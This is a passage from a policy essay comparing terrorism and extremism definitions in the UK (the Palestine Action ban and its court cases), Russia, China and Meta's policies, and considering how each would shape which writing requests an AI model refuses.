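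The lists would also leave out purely American far-right groups. A local Ku Klux Klan chapter with no foreign ties cannot go on either list, although the State Department did list the Terrorgram Collective, a white supremacist network that operates across borders, in January 2025. A model with no other rule would write the Klan chapter's recruitment leaflet but refuse to help the clinic in Lebanon buy medicine.

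## The United Kingdom: Palestine Action and damage to property

British law counts serious damage to property as terrorism if the purpose is political, even when it hurts nobody. In July 2025 the government relied on that rule to ban Palestine Action, a protest group that breaks into arms factories. The ban put the group in the same legal category as al-Qaida and Hezbollah (Al-Monitor, *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court*, 2026). Police have since arrested thousands of people for expressing support for the group. If the legal definition of terrorism had required an intention to kill, injure or take hostages, the government would have struggled to ban Palestine Action.

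### The definition and the offences

Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2000 has three main requirements. A person must use or threaten serious action, must mean to influence a government or intimidate the public, and must act for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The case summary in the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Ammori)* (2026) lists five kinds of action that qualify:

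- serious violence against a person
- serious damage to property
- endangering someone else's life
- creating a serious risk to public health or safety
- action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system

Any one of these is enough. Almost every campaigner hopes to influence a government, so the kind of action usually determines whether the definition is met. The government can be foreign, so a dissident who wrecks a dictator's empty troop train would meet all three requirements, and the Act makes no exception for a just cause.

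The Home Secretary may proscribe an organisation they believe is "concerned in terrorism", if both Houses of Parliament agree. The phrase covers committing terrorism, preparing for it and promoting it.

Once a group is banned, belonging to it or inviting support for it is a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. The same maximum applies to expressing an opinion that supports the group while being reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. Displaying something in public that arouses reasonable suspicion of support carries up to six months in prison. Raising money for the group is a separate offence, which also carries up to 14 years.

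The Supreme Court upheld the recklessness offence in February 2026, in a case about two people accused of supporting Hamas. One had called the attacks of 7 October 2023 "a victory" in a speech the next day. According to *R v ABJ (Appellant); R v BDN (Appellant)* (2026), sharing a banned group's aims is not an offence, so a person may support Palestinian statehood without supporting Hamas. The speaker must know that the words support the organisation but need not know that it is banned, because anyone can check the government's list online. Tomkins (2026), in *On ABJ*, found the result unsurprising because the courts had already upheld related offences.

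### What Palestine Action did

Huda Ammori co-founded Palestine Action in 2020. Its main target is Elbit Systems UK, whose Israeli parent company is a major supplier to Israel's armed forces. It also targets banks, insurers and landlords that deal with Elbit. Police have counted 385 "direct actions" since the group began, according to the High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026). Most involved crimes such as spraying paint or damaging buildings.

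The government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) classed three of the 385 as terrorism. The first was a 2022 raid on a Thales defence factory in Glasgow, which caused more than £1 million of damage, including to submarine parts. Staff feared for their safety when the raiders threw smoke bombs and pyrotechnics into an area where people were evacuating. The second was a break-in at Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary in Kent, in June 2024.

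The third was the most violent. In August 2024 activists entered Elbit's warehouse near Bristol with sledgehammers, axes and whips. Two police officers and a security guard were injured. One of the officers was struck with a sledgehammer and had a serious back injury.

JTAC also relied on the group's *Underground Manual*, a 2023 guide to forming secret cells, picking targets and avoiding arrest. It recommends "an efficient sledgehammer". Ammori said the manual was tongue-in-cheek, but the judges read it as an unmistakable invitation to commit criminal damage.

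### The government's reasons

Officials began considering a ban in late 2024. Ammori's lawsuit made public much of the advice they gave the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, in March 2025. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) records that the advisers knew of no earlier case in which a government had banned an organisation for serious damage to property. They still unanimously recommended a ban, because the attacks were becoming more serious and JTAC expected another attack within a year that would amount to terrorism.

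Counter-terrorism police argued that prosecuting individual activists did not deal with the network's leaders, training and money. Officials thought heavy penalties would deter supporters rather than embolden them. The Foreign Office found no significant foreign policy reason for a ban, so this listing differs from many of the American ones.

On 20 June 2025 activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air base, and damaged two military aircraft with paint and, according to a Home Office official, crowbars. Cooper confirmed her decision that day. She told Parliament that the group had attacked firms supplying Ukraine and NATO, that its members had shown they were willing to use violence, and that peaceful pro-Palestinian protest would stay legal. The ban took effect on 5 July.

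Officials were wrong about deterrence. Many supporters sought arrest by holding signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." According to a report carried by Newswav, government data showed 1,630 arrests linked to the group in the year to September 2025. *High Court Rules UK Terrorism Ban on Palestine Action Unlawful* (2026), from Consortium News, whose coverage was openly hostile to the ban, reports that police had arrested more than 2,700 people for showing support by February 2026. Protests continued, and Gaydio reported 117 arrests outside a London court on one day in July. More than 700 cases were waiting in the criminal courts of England and Wales in June.

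### The court rulings

Ammori sued before the ban began. On 4 July 2025 a High Court judge refused to suspend it while her case went ahead, and the Court of Appeal also refused that night. On 30 July the High Court judge allowed the case to proceed on two of her eight grounds.

The government appealed, arguing that she should ask the Home Secretary to remove the group from the list and, if refused, go to a special tribunal. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in October 2025. It held that Parliament had designed that procedure mainly for groups whose circumstances had changed, and it widened her case to four grounds.

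On 13 February 2026 three High Court judges ruled the ban unlawful. They found that Cooper had broken her own policy by counting the extra police powers as a reason for the ban, since every ban brings those powers. They also held that the group's terrorist acts had not reached the "level, scale and persistence" that would justify such a heavy restriction on free speech and assembly. They did not accept, however, that the group was non-violent or that it belonged to the tradition of Gandhi and the American civil rights movement. On 25 February they quashed the ban but suspended their order to let the government appeal, so supporting the group was still a crime.

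Five Court of Appeal judges reversed that decision on 15 June. They held that Cooper could weigh all the group's actions, including non-terrorist ones, as well as the practical benefits of a ban. They accepted that many law-abiding people might now be afraid to protest for Palestinians at all, and that her decision "may have been borderline". But they thought a minister answerable to Parliament was better placed than judges to assess a future threat. Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, sees the ruling as adding broad ministerial powers to an already broad law.

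The Supreme Court agreed in July to hear a further appeal, limited to whether the ban is compatible with the rights to free expression and assembly. It heard the case on 4 and 5 November and had not ruled by early December. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), Ammori argues that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorism. Three out of 385 is slightly less, at about 0.8 per cent. A separate challenge was under way in Scotland.

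Ammori never disputed in court that the group was "concerned in terrorism" as the Act defines it, so the courts have ruled on whether Cooper followed her own policy and a fair procedure, and on whether the ban was discriminatory or restricted people's rights too much. A victory for Ammori would therefore free the group's supporters but leave the definition in section 1 unchanged.

### The same facts under a narrower definition

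Saul's model definition excludes property damage unless it is a direct means of causing death or injury. It would probably exclude the Glasgow and Kent raids, because the evidence indicates that the raiders came to break equipment. It would probably also exclude the damage at Brize Norton, though judges never had to decide whether that damage was terrorism under British law.

The Bristol raid is harder to classify. If the person who swung the sledgehammer at an officer meant to cause serious injury, the act could meet the first requirement of a narrower definition. It would still have to be an attempt to terrorise the public or compel a government, and a raider who hits an officer to escape is doing neither. JTAC noted that Palestine Action published footage of the damage at Bristol but not of the assaults. That suggests the group did not think injuries helped its cause, although it also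 celebrated those who took part.

Under the narrower definition the government would have had one doubtful incident instead of three. It would also have lost most of its case that the group prepared for and promoted terrorism, since the manual is about damaging property. A definition that requires intent to cause bodily harm would also exclude the Act's other categories, such as serious risk to public safety, which ministers might otherwise have tried to apply to the smoke bombs in Glasgow.

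### Whether property damage belongs in the definition

The best argument for the British rule is that people can coerce a country without trying to kill anyone. In 1996 the IRA phoned in warnings before its lorry bomb wrecked the centre of Manchester. Nobody died, though more than 200 people were injured, and the bombers could have said they wanted the streets empty. A definition that requires an intention to kill or injure might exclude such an attack, as well as cutting an undersea cable or burning out an unstaffed substation.

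The High Court thought many people would struggle to see how smashing up a building could be non-violent. It also said that people who bring sledgehammers to damage property, and are determined not to be caught, may end up injuring somebody, as happened in Bristol.

But the Manchester bomb would count as terrorism in Britain even without the property element, because it endangered lives and public safety. That element is needed only for damage that puts nobody in serious danger, which ordinary criminal law can already punish with prison. A ban therefore adds little to the punishment a saboteur faces. It has a much greater effect on a retired teacher holding a cardboard sign supporting the group, which was not a crime before July 2025.

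The property-damage element also covers far more than governments want to ban. Ammori pointed to an animal rights group that had caused about £1 million of damage in a campaign against a life sciences building. The government had never assessed that group as terrorist, and the Court of Appeal held that this was enough to distinguish it from Palestine Action. The judges also contrasted Palestine Action with the suffragettes, who in their view acted openly. But some suffragettes secretly planted bombs and burned down empty houses between 1912 and 1914. Section 1 would easily cover those attacks, and a model that applied it without the discretion a minister has might refuse to write a tribute to Emmeline Pankhurst.

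Saul, who intervened in the case, overstated the difference between British law and the law of other European states by submitting that serious damage to property is not terrorism in those states. European Union law treats extensive destruction as terrorism if it has the required terrorist aim and is likely to endanger life or cause major economic loss. British law requires the damage to be "serious", but not that it be likely to have either of those effects.

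An independent commission chaired by Declan Morgan, a former Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, proposed a compromise in November 2025. Property damage would count as terrorism only if it created a serious risk to life, national security or public safety, or involved arson, explosives or firearms. It would also have to be intended to coerce, compel or subvert a government, because the intention merely to influence one is too common to be the test. This would exclude most vandalism but not necessarily Palestine Action's, since ministers could argue that damaging submarine parts and military aircraft threatens national security. The existing definition had not changed when the Supreme Court took up Ammori's case.

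Including property damage in the definition of terrorism hardly affects which requests for practical help an AI model refuses, because a rule against helping with crime already covers planning a raid on a factory. If the developer classes the raid as terrorism, the model would also refuse other kinds of requests, such as writing a poem that praises the raiders or an appeal for their legal costs.

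### The 2024 definition of extremism

Britain also has an official definition of extremism, which creates no criminal offence. The Conservative government published it in March 2024 to help ministers and officials decide which organisations to meet or fund. It covers promoting an ideology based on "violence, hatred or intolerance" that has one of three aims:

- to negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms
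- to undermine, overturn or replace Britain's liberal parliamentary democracy
- to intentionally create a permissive environment for others to do either of these

The definition does not require violence. Michael Gove, the minister responsible, named five organisations that officials would assess against it, including the far-right group Patriotic Alternative and the Muslim Association of Britain. An organisation wrongly judged extremist would lose meetings and grants, and its reputation would suffer. A model that copied the definition would use it to refuse work for private citizens, and would have to determine which religious and political views are intolerant enough to qualify.

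Palestine Action fits this definition less easily than the terrorism one. Closing an arms company is not an attack on parliamentary democracy, so to call the group extremist, the government would have to argue that it aims to destroy the rights of Elbit's staff or owners. A group can therefore be terrorist in British law without clearly being extremist in British policy, which means that extremism is not always the wider category.

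### What a chatbot may write in Britain

Suppose a user in Leeds asks a chatbot for help with several pieces of writing. A speech against Elbit's factories is lawful, because it supports one of the group's aims and not the group itself. A letter asking an MP to lift the ban is normally lawful too, if it argues about civil liberties and doesn't encourage support for the organisation. The user would probably commit an offence by carrying a placard in the street that reads "I support Palestine Action", or by putting a fundraising page for the group online.

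It is less clear that the developer would commit a crime by supplying the words. The support offences concern a person who expresses an opinion or invites support, and a company could argue that its model had done neither on its behalf. British law also punishes people who assist a crime while believing that it will happen, which again raises the problem of corporate knowledge, because no employee may have seen the request.

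The Online Safety Act 2023 separately requires services that let users share content with each other to take proportionate steps to keep illegal content away from people in Britain, and to remove it quickly once they know about it. The strictest duties apply to certain offences, including supporting a proscribed organisation. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

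Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its answers, or bots they have made, with other users of the service. The Act also covers AI tools that search several websites, although a slogan the model composes is not obviously a search result. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time and does not search the web fell outside the Act. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap by putting all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, so a developer planning for Britain should expect those duties to apply.

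Even then, a service would have to decide whether the text was illegal, which for this offence partly depends on someone's state of mind. Under the Act, the relevant state of mind for text that a bot produces is that of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, who could be the user or the developer. A draft in a private conversation is also much less likely to cause the harm Parliament had in mind than a post that thousands of people read.

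In Britain, a model could sensibly decline to write the placard or the fundraising page, explain that the group is banned, and offer to write about Gaza, Elbit or the ban itself. OpenAI's clause on local law would also have the model disclose that a legal requirement had limited its answer. The explanation may help the user more than the refusal, because someone who had read in February 2026 that judges had found the ban unlawful could easily have thought it was safe to hold up a sign. A model that found the same headlines but not the later order could have made the same mistake.

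### The same request from elsewhere

The British ban on expressing support for Palestine Action does not apply to a student in Dublin who asks for an essay defending the group, though there are narrow exceptions for some offences committed abroad. British law therefore gives a developer little reason to refuse the request. If the developer applied the British list of banned groups everywhere, a ban that British judges called possibly borderline would limit what people in other countries could write.

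The United States sanctioned Palestine Action in August 2026, which is a separate reason why an American developer should not write a newsletter for the group's press officer, wherever that person lives. The sanctions do not stop the student from arguing the group's case independently.

The British ban applies in Belfast but not in Dublin, and the conversation may not show which city the student is in. The model could write the essay and add that publishing support for the group may be a crime in the United Kingdom. A student in Dublin would also need that warning before taking the essay to a rally across the border.

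## Russia and China: extremism laws that do not require violence

While Britain's definition of terrorism covers breaking factory equipment, Russia and China have extremism laws that can apply when nobody has broken or threatened anything. Russian courts have used theirs against a pacifist church, an anti-corruption campaign and a social media company. Regional rules in Xinjiang, in western China, treat some beards and baby names as signs of extremism.

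Few developers would choose either country's definition for worldwide use, but a model could absorb parts of both without anyone deciding that it should. China applies its definition to AI services offered there, and Russian lists have already reached foreign databases.

### The Shanghai conventions

On 15 June 2001 Russia, China and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security bloc that India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus have since joined. The same day they signed *The Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism* (2001). Zhang writes in *Fighting Extremism*, a study for the US Library of Congress, that China also links the three domestically, as the "three forces" of separatism, terrorism and religious extremism.

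The convention's definition of extremism does require violence. It covers acts aimed at using violence to seize or keep power, change a state's constitutional system, or attack public security. A literal reading would include a president who used the army to stay in office after losing an election. The convention defines separatism as an act intended to violate a state's territorial integrity, but it is unclear whether the act has to be violent.

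The violence requirement has little effect, because the same article lets members keep broader definitions in their own laws. OSCE ODIHR's *Note on the Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism* (2020) found that members must in principle cooperate, including on extradition, even when the requesting country uses a broader definition. A member may refuse if the act is not an offence under its own law, but that protects few people when its neighbours' laws are equally broad.

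A second treaty, the *Convention of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization on combating Extremism* (2017), weakened the requirement further. It defines extremism as ideology and practices aimed at resolving political, social, racial, national or religious conflicts through "violent and other unconstitutional actions", so the actions need not be violent. The treaty's list of extremist acts includes stirring up political discord and promoting the superiority of people with a particular political affiliation, which would cover a lot of ordinary election campaigning.

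This treaty also requires members to penalise internet access providers that ignore official orders to block extremist material. Members must also make companies, including local branches of foreign ones, liable for involvement in extremism. China Daily's *Top legislature ratifies SCO convention on countering extremism* (2018) reports that China ratified the treaty in December 2018, excluding Hong Kong and Macao. It took effect for Russia in October 2019.

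### Russia's law of 2002

Russia passed its extremism law, *On the Counteraction of Extremist Activity*, in July 2002. In an English translation, the original law prohibited inciting conflict between races, nationalities or religions, as well as social hatred "associated with violence or calls for violence". The condition about violence seems to apply only to social hatred in this translation, so the law may always have banned inciting religious conflict even without violence. By 2007 parliament had removed the condition altogether.

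A later English text, the Russian Federation's *On Countering Extremist Activities* (2002), includes amendments up to October 2020. Its long definition of extremism still includes terrorism and the forcible overthrow of the constitution. It also covers:

- inciting social, racial, national or religious strife
- claiming that people are superior or inferior because of their religion, race, language or social background
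- violating Russia's territorial integrity, including by giving up part of its territory
- using the symbols of a banned organisation, except to turn people against it
- knowingly making a false public accusation that an official committed extremist crimes in office
- helping with any of these, including by providing information services

None of these items mentions violence. The drafters could have required it, as they did for obstructing an election or a state body, which counts as extremism only when someone uses or threatens violence.

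The item on religious superiority would cover most sermons. Parliament evidently saw the problem and added an article that protects only the Bible, the Quran, the Tanakh and the Kangyur (a Tibetan Buddhist canon) from being classed as extremist. After experts advised that the Jehovah's Witnesses' translation of the Bible was not a Bible, a court in Vyborg banned it in August 2017.

In Russia, prosecutors or the Justice Ministry can ask a court to ban an organisation. If the court agrees, the government publishes the organisation's name and a description of its symbols. A separate federal list covers books, videos and other materials. Since September 2025, anyone who knowingly searches online for material on that list risks a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, even if they share nothing.

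In its 2012 opinion *Russia*, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted that Russia had a legitimate interest in fighting extremism. But it found that some of the activities listed in the country's extremism law involved no violence, and that the law's wording gave officials too much discretion. It did not think the government's assurances of restraint were enough.

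### Jehovah's Witnesses

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse military service and have no record of political violence. In April 2017, Russia's Supreme Court dissolved their national centre and 395 local organisations, according to the European Court of Human Rights in *Taganrog LRO and Others v. Russia* (2022). They are a real example of a peaceful religious minority whose newsletter a model would refuse to help with under a badly written rule.

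The ban led quickly to prison sentences. Dennis Christensen, a Danish Witness in Oryol, received six years in 2019. The evidence that he had led a banned organisation included his opening the building for services, organising the cleaning, choosing who gave sermons and reminding people to donate. By September 2021 prosecutors had charged 559 Witnesses and courts had convicted 133, according to the European Court of Human Rights. In October 2021 Russia's Supreme Court advised that worship alone is not a crime if it does not continue a banned organisation's activities, but prosecutions went on.

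The Russian government argued that the Witnesses proclaimed the superiority of their faith, urged followers to refuse blood transfusions, and took children preaching without the other parent's consent. The European judges replied that believing one's own religion to be the true one is a "cornerstone of almost any religious system". They found no evidence of violence, hatred or coercion, and held that the definition of extremism was too broad for people to know what it forbade. Russia had left the Council of Europe three months before the judgment and has refused to carry it out.

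The law also affects secular writing. In 2009 a court in Tatarstan gave a Tatar activist an 18-month suspended sentence for six blog texts about history, the religious rights of Tatars and Muslims, and government policy. The European Court of Human Rights later found that prosecutors had treated discussion of minority rights as extremism without evidence of incitement to violence. A model that followed the Russian court's reading could give little help with a school essay on the same subjects.

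### Navalny's foundation

Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation published investigations into the wealth of Russian officials. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Kremlin Seeks Terrorist Label for Russian Dissidents Abroad* lists the labels Russia has applied to the foundation and its American arm. The government called the Russian foundation a "foreign agent" in 2019, and a court ruled it extremist in 2021. Russia labeled the American arm a foreign agent in 2022 and an "undesirable organization" in 2023. On 27 November 2025, almost two years after Navalny died in an Arctic prison, Russia's Supreme Court declared it a terrorist organization.

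Mediazona's *Fear of “sudden unrest or an unpredictable event”* (2025) describes the court's reasoning in the ruling, which gives the foundation the same legal status as ISIS. The judge objected to the foundation's "Smart Voting" project, which told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party, and to its pressure on Russian business leaders. To link the foundation with terrorism, the court relied heavily on an earlier verdict against Navalny's ally Leonid Volkov for "justifying terrorism" online.

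According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Navalny's Anti-Corruption Group a Terrorist Organization* (2025), the judge in the case against Navalny's group had also presided over the case that took the Taliban off Russia's terrorist list. A model that relied on the Russian list in December 2025 would have written a press release for the Taliban but not for Navalny's anti-corruption group.

A foreign company can follow these decisions without meaning to. In July 2025 the digital bank Revolut told Volkov, who lives in exile, that it was closing his account, citing an order from a competent authority. It later restored the account and apologised. Volkov blamed commercial screening services, which combine official lists from around the world, including Russia's. An AI developer that trained a classifier on such a database could make the same mistake. A user refused help with a tribute to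 Navalny would be less likely to find out why than a customer whose bank account had been closed.

### Meta and the "LGBT movement"

A Moscow court banned Meta's activities in Russia as extremist on 21 March 2022. After the invasion of Ukraine, the company had temporarily allowed some posts calling for violence against Russian soldiers, so violence was at least part of the complaint. *Court decision on “extremism” of Facebook and Instagram* (Richter, 2022) reports that the court also cited Meta's treatment of Russian state media and its failure to remove posts that regulators considered illegal.

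The ban covered Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, which the court thought lacked tools for public broadcasting. Interfax (2022) reported that the ruling did not forbid ordinary people and firms to use the two networks. So a model that refused to explain Instagram's privacy settings would be stricter than the Russian court. Meta also develops AI, so a model trained on Russia's list would have to treat a competing developer as extremist.

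On 30 November 2023, the Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no members, officers or address. International IDEA's *“International LGBT movement” is extremist, court says* (2023) reports that activists tried and failed to register an organisation under that name so they could attend the closed hearing. Taking part in the movement or funding it can bring up to 12 years in prison. The authorities can also freeze suspects' bank accounts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia: Supreme Court Bans “LGBT Movement” as “Extremist”* (2023).

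Since the movement has no formal members, police and courts have had to decide what counts as belonging to it. The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Outlaws Top LGBTQ+ Rights Group as 'Extremist'* (2026) reports that they have raided bars and punished people for displaying rainbow flags, jewellery and posters. In April 2026 a court in St Petersburg banned the Russian LGBT Network, which is an actual organisation. Listing banned groups normally makes a rule more predictable, but listing a group that doesn't exist makes it less predictable.

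The register continues to grow. On 12 November 2026 the Supreme Court banned Yellow Ribbon, a Ukrainian movement that asks people in Russian-occupied territory to put up Ukrainian flags and yellow ribbons. The court said the group was directed by Ukrainian intelligence and threatened Russia's territorial integrity. When the newspaper Kommersant reported the ruling, it added in brackets after the group's name that Russia had banned it as extremist. Training data that includes Russian news will contain that label thousands of times, usually without the reasons for the ban.

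### What Russian chatbots do

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, makes the assistant Alice. In January 2026, the research project Policy Genome published a test of Alice and five foreign chatbots, using seven questions related to Russian claims about the war in Ukraine (Euronews, 2026). Samokhodskyi, the project's founder, writes in *I tested Russia's AI* that when asked in Russian, Alice generated answers blaming Ukraine and the West for starting the war and calling the Bucha massacre staged.

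At other times Alice declines to answer. Respublica, a Lithuanian outlet strongly critical of Russia, describes a stock reply in which the assistant says it might be wrong about some topics and had better stay silent on them. The outlet also cites researchers at Ghent University, who compared 14 models in six languages and found the most political censorship in two Russian ones, YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat. These tests were mainly about the war, so they don't show whether the companies work from the register of banned organisations.

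A Russian developer can't make itself safe just by refusing more, because officials have also complained about assistants that don't answer. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, chairman of the president's human rights council, criticised Yandex and the social network VKontakte because their assistants would not discuss Bucha or the status of Donetsk and Luhansk. He had expected harsh Western propaganda from ChatGPT and was surprised by its answers (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, 2024). After YandexGPT stopped answering a question about the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod, former president Dmitry Medvedev said such evasions gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as foreign agents (The Bell, *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot*).

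### China's counter-terrorism law and the Xinjiang rules

China's Counter-Terrorism Law took effect on 1 January 2016. Its definition of terrorism covers "propositions" as well as actions that use violence, destruction or intimidation for political or ideological ends. The law describes extremism only in passing, as inciting hatred or discrimination, or advocating violence, by distorting religious teachings or by other means. A person can therefore be an extremist under the law without advocating violence.

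A draft contained a fuller definition, which covered thoughts as well as speech and acts, but legislators dropped it from the final text. A Chinese article on the Marxism Research Network says the concept still needs clarifying. Police can nevertheless detain people for up to 15 days for minor cases of promoting extremism or possessing extremist material. More serious cases are crimes. Internet companies must watch for extremist content, delete it, keep records and report it to the police.

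Xinjiang, home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, adopted its Regulation on De-extremification in March 2017. The regulation defines 15 kinds of behaviour as extremist. Some would trouble any government, such as driving people of another ethnicity from their homes or forcing others to take part in religious activities. Others are private choices:

- wearing a face-covering veil
- spreading religious fanaticism through an "irregular" beard or choice of name
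- extending the idea of halal beyond food to interfere in secular life
- refusing public services such as radio and television
- marrying or divorcing by religious rites without the legal formalities
- deliberately undermining family planning policy

The last item on the list is any other extremist speech or behaviour, so the list is open-ended. In October 2018 regional authorities amended the regulation to provide for "vocational skills" centres, where they were already holding very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

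The UN human rights office's assessment, published on 31 August 2022, found that vague definitions gave officials wide discretion and that officials had treated ordinary religious practice as a warning sign. It concluded that arbitrary and discriminatory detention on this scale might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the assessment as disinformation invented by hostile forces. That October the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating it, so a developer that deferred to a majority of governments would have had no judgment from the council to follow.

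### The East Turkistan Islamic Movement

Many Uyghurs call their homeland East Turkistan, a name Beijing associates with separatism. The East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM) was a small Uyghur militant group in Afghanistan. The United States imposed terrorist sanctions on ETIM in September 2002, while seeking support for its wider campaign against terrorism, and the UN added the group to its al-Qaida list on 11 September that year.

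The American evidence was weak in at least one respect. The Treasury blamed ETIM for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths in China. Those figures matched a Chinese government report published that January, but the report had attributed the attacks to several "East Turkistan" organisations. Pakistani troops killed ETIM's leader in 2003. A successor, the Turkistan Islamic Party, later sent fighters to Syria and released videos praising attacks in China. UN monitors treat it and ETIM as one group.

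In 2004 the United States also put ETIM on a list that bars members of terrorist groups from entering the country. It removed the group in the autumn of 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that ETIM still existed. Yet in February 2018 American forces had announced air strikes on ETIM training sites in Afghanistan. China accused Washington of double standards. The removal came as relations between the two governments were deteriorating sharply, and it did not address the Treasury's older sanctions or the UN entry.

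A rule that handles the militants correctly could still misclassify other people. For example, a classifier that learned the term "East Turkistan" mainly from official documents about terrorism might block a request to translate a poem by a Uyghur exile who uses the name for his birthplace.

### How China tests AI models

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which came into force on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies and users must not generate content that promotes terrorism or extremism, incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The measures don't define extremism, so its meaning has to come from the older laws. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter.

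A technical standard, TC260-003, turned this into a test in February 2024, and a national standard based on it followed in November 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks, one of which is promoting terrorism or extremism. A company has to prepare three sets of questions and sample from each:

- From at least 2,000 general questions it tests 1,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
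- From at least 500 questions the model should refuse, it tests 300 or more, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
- From at least 500 questions the model should answer, it tests 300 or more, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

With the minimum samples, a model may answer at most 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and refuse at most 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question that mentions Uyghurs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no comparable limits for either kind of error.

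But the company writes the questions itself, and needs only 20 about extremism among those its model should refuse. A cautious company could use requests for bomb-making propaganda or questions about veils and detention centres, and meet the required refusal rate with either. The standard measures how consistently a model refuses, but the company has to guess what regulators count as extremism. Foreign developers who build on a Chinese model may also inherit the refusals that result from that guess.

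### The attacks behind the laws

Both governments passed these laws after attacks that killed many civilians. Bombs in Russian apartment blocks killed about 300 people in 1999, and racist gangs were murdering migrants in Russian cities when parliament took up the extremism bill. More recently, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, and ISIS claimed the attack. In China, ethnic riots in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, killed 197 people in 2009 by the official count. Attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in March 2014, and two months later bombers killed 39 at a market in Urumqi.

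Officials in both countries argue that the state must act against extremist ideas before anyone acts on them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the entry into force of the SCO Convention* (2019) calls extremism a breeding ground for terrorism. In an interview published by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (2017), its secretary-general, Rashid Alimov, pointed to an upsurge in extremist crime worldwide. China's 2019 white paper on Xinjiang credits the government's policies with preventing any terrorist attack there since the end of 2016.

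Some early intervention is reasonable, since a government shouldn't have to wait for an attack before acting against a recruiter. But a definition limited to violence and incitement to violence would have covered the recruiters for every one of these attacks. A broader definition adds only people who neither commit violence nor incite it. China's claim about Xinjiang is hard to assess, because mass detention and surveillance might stop some attacks whether or not beards are connected to them.

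### Obeying these laws everywhere or nowhere

A model that applied Russian law worldwide would refuse to write a Jehovah's Witness newsletter in Brazil, a flyer for a Pride march in Madrid or a donation page for Navalny's foundation in New York. It would have difficulty helping a Texan preacher write a sermon claiming that only Christians are saved. If the developer added the Xinjiang list, the model might also refuse to write a label for halal shampoo in Malaysia or to suggest religious names for a baby in Cairo.

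Even then, a model could not satisfy every government. Russian law treats Donetsk as part of Russia, while Ukraine makes it a crime to justify the Russian occupation. If a model gave users in both countries the same answer about which country Donetsk belongs to, it would break the law in one of them. It could avoid this only by giving different answers in each country or declining to answer.

American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have less to lose by ignoring both laws because they already leave Russia and China off their lists of supported countries. China can block a foreign service that breaks its AI rules, but it already blocks most foreign AI services. Russia can fine the company, ban it or add it to the same register as Meta. A developer with staff in Russia faces more risk. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed Navalny's voting app from their Russian stores after officials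 threatened to prosecute their local employees.

Users who reach the model through a VPN are in greater danger than the developer. Someone in Kazan who asks for a leaflet about Jehovah's Witnesses could go to prison for distributing it, while the developer would only lose a user it doesn't officially serve. The model can write the leaflet, but it should first warn the user about the ban, and it should not assume that a person who asks in Russian is in Russia.

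## Meta's list and the industry's shared database

Social media companies had to write worldwide rules about extremists years before AI developers did. In 2012, Facebook first banned organisations with a record of terrorism or violent crime, according to The Intercept's *Revealed*, a 2021 investigation. Congress and the UN were then increasingly worried about terrorists recruiting online. Facebook's owner, Meta, now keeps its own list of thousands of people and groups, including everyone on the main American terrorist lists. Meta also belongs to an industry forum that runs a shared database of terrorist images and videos, which began with the UN's list. In both cases the companies found official lists too narrow and added their own criteria.

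### Who is on Meta's list

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* divides listed groups into two tiers. Tier 1 contains terrorist groups, hate groups and criminal organisations. It automatically includes every Foreign Terrorist Organization and Specially Designated Global Terrorist, and drug traffickers sanctioned under a separate American programme. Hezbollah is therefore in Tier 1, and so is Autistici/Inventati, the Italian email collective that the United States sanctioned in August 2026.

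Meta can also list a group that no government has designated. Under its own definition, a terrorist is a person or organisation outside government that meets these conditions:

- They commit planned violence, advocate it or give it substantial support.
- The violence causes, or is an attempt to cause, death or serious harm to civilians or others who are not fighting. Significant property damage counts if it is linked to such harm.
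- They intend to coerce, intimidate or influence the public, a government or an international organisation.
- Their goal is political, religious or ideological.

Under Meta's definition, as in British law, an intention to influence a government is enough, but property damage that puts nobody in danger doesn't count. The definition excludes states, although Meta's list includes some state officials through the American lists. The Iranian general Qassem Soleimani was on Meta's list in 2021.

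Meta can list a hate group that has not committed violence. It looks for some combination of violence or threats, repeated hate speech, and support for hateful ideologies or other hate groups. Under these criteria, it can list a local Ku Klux Klan chapter with no foreign ties.

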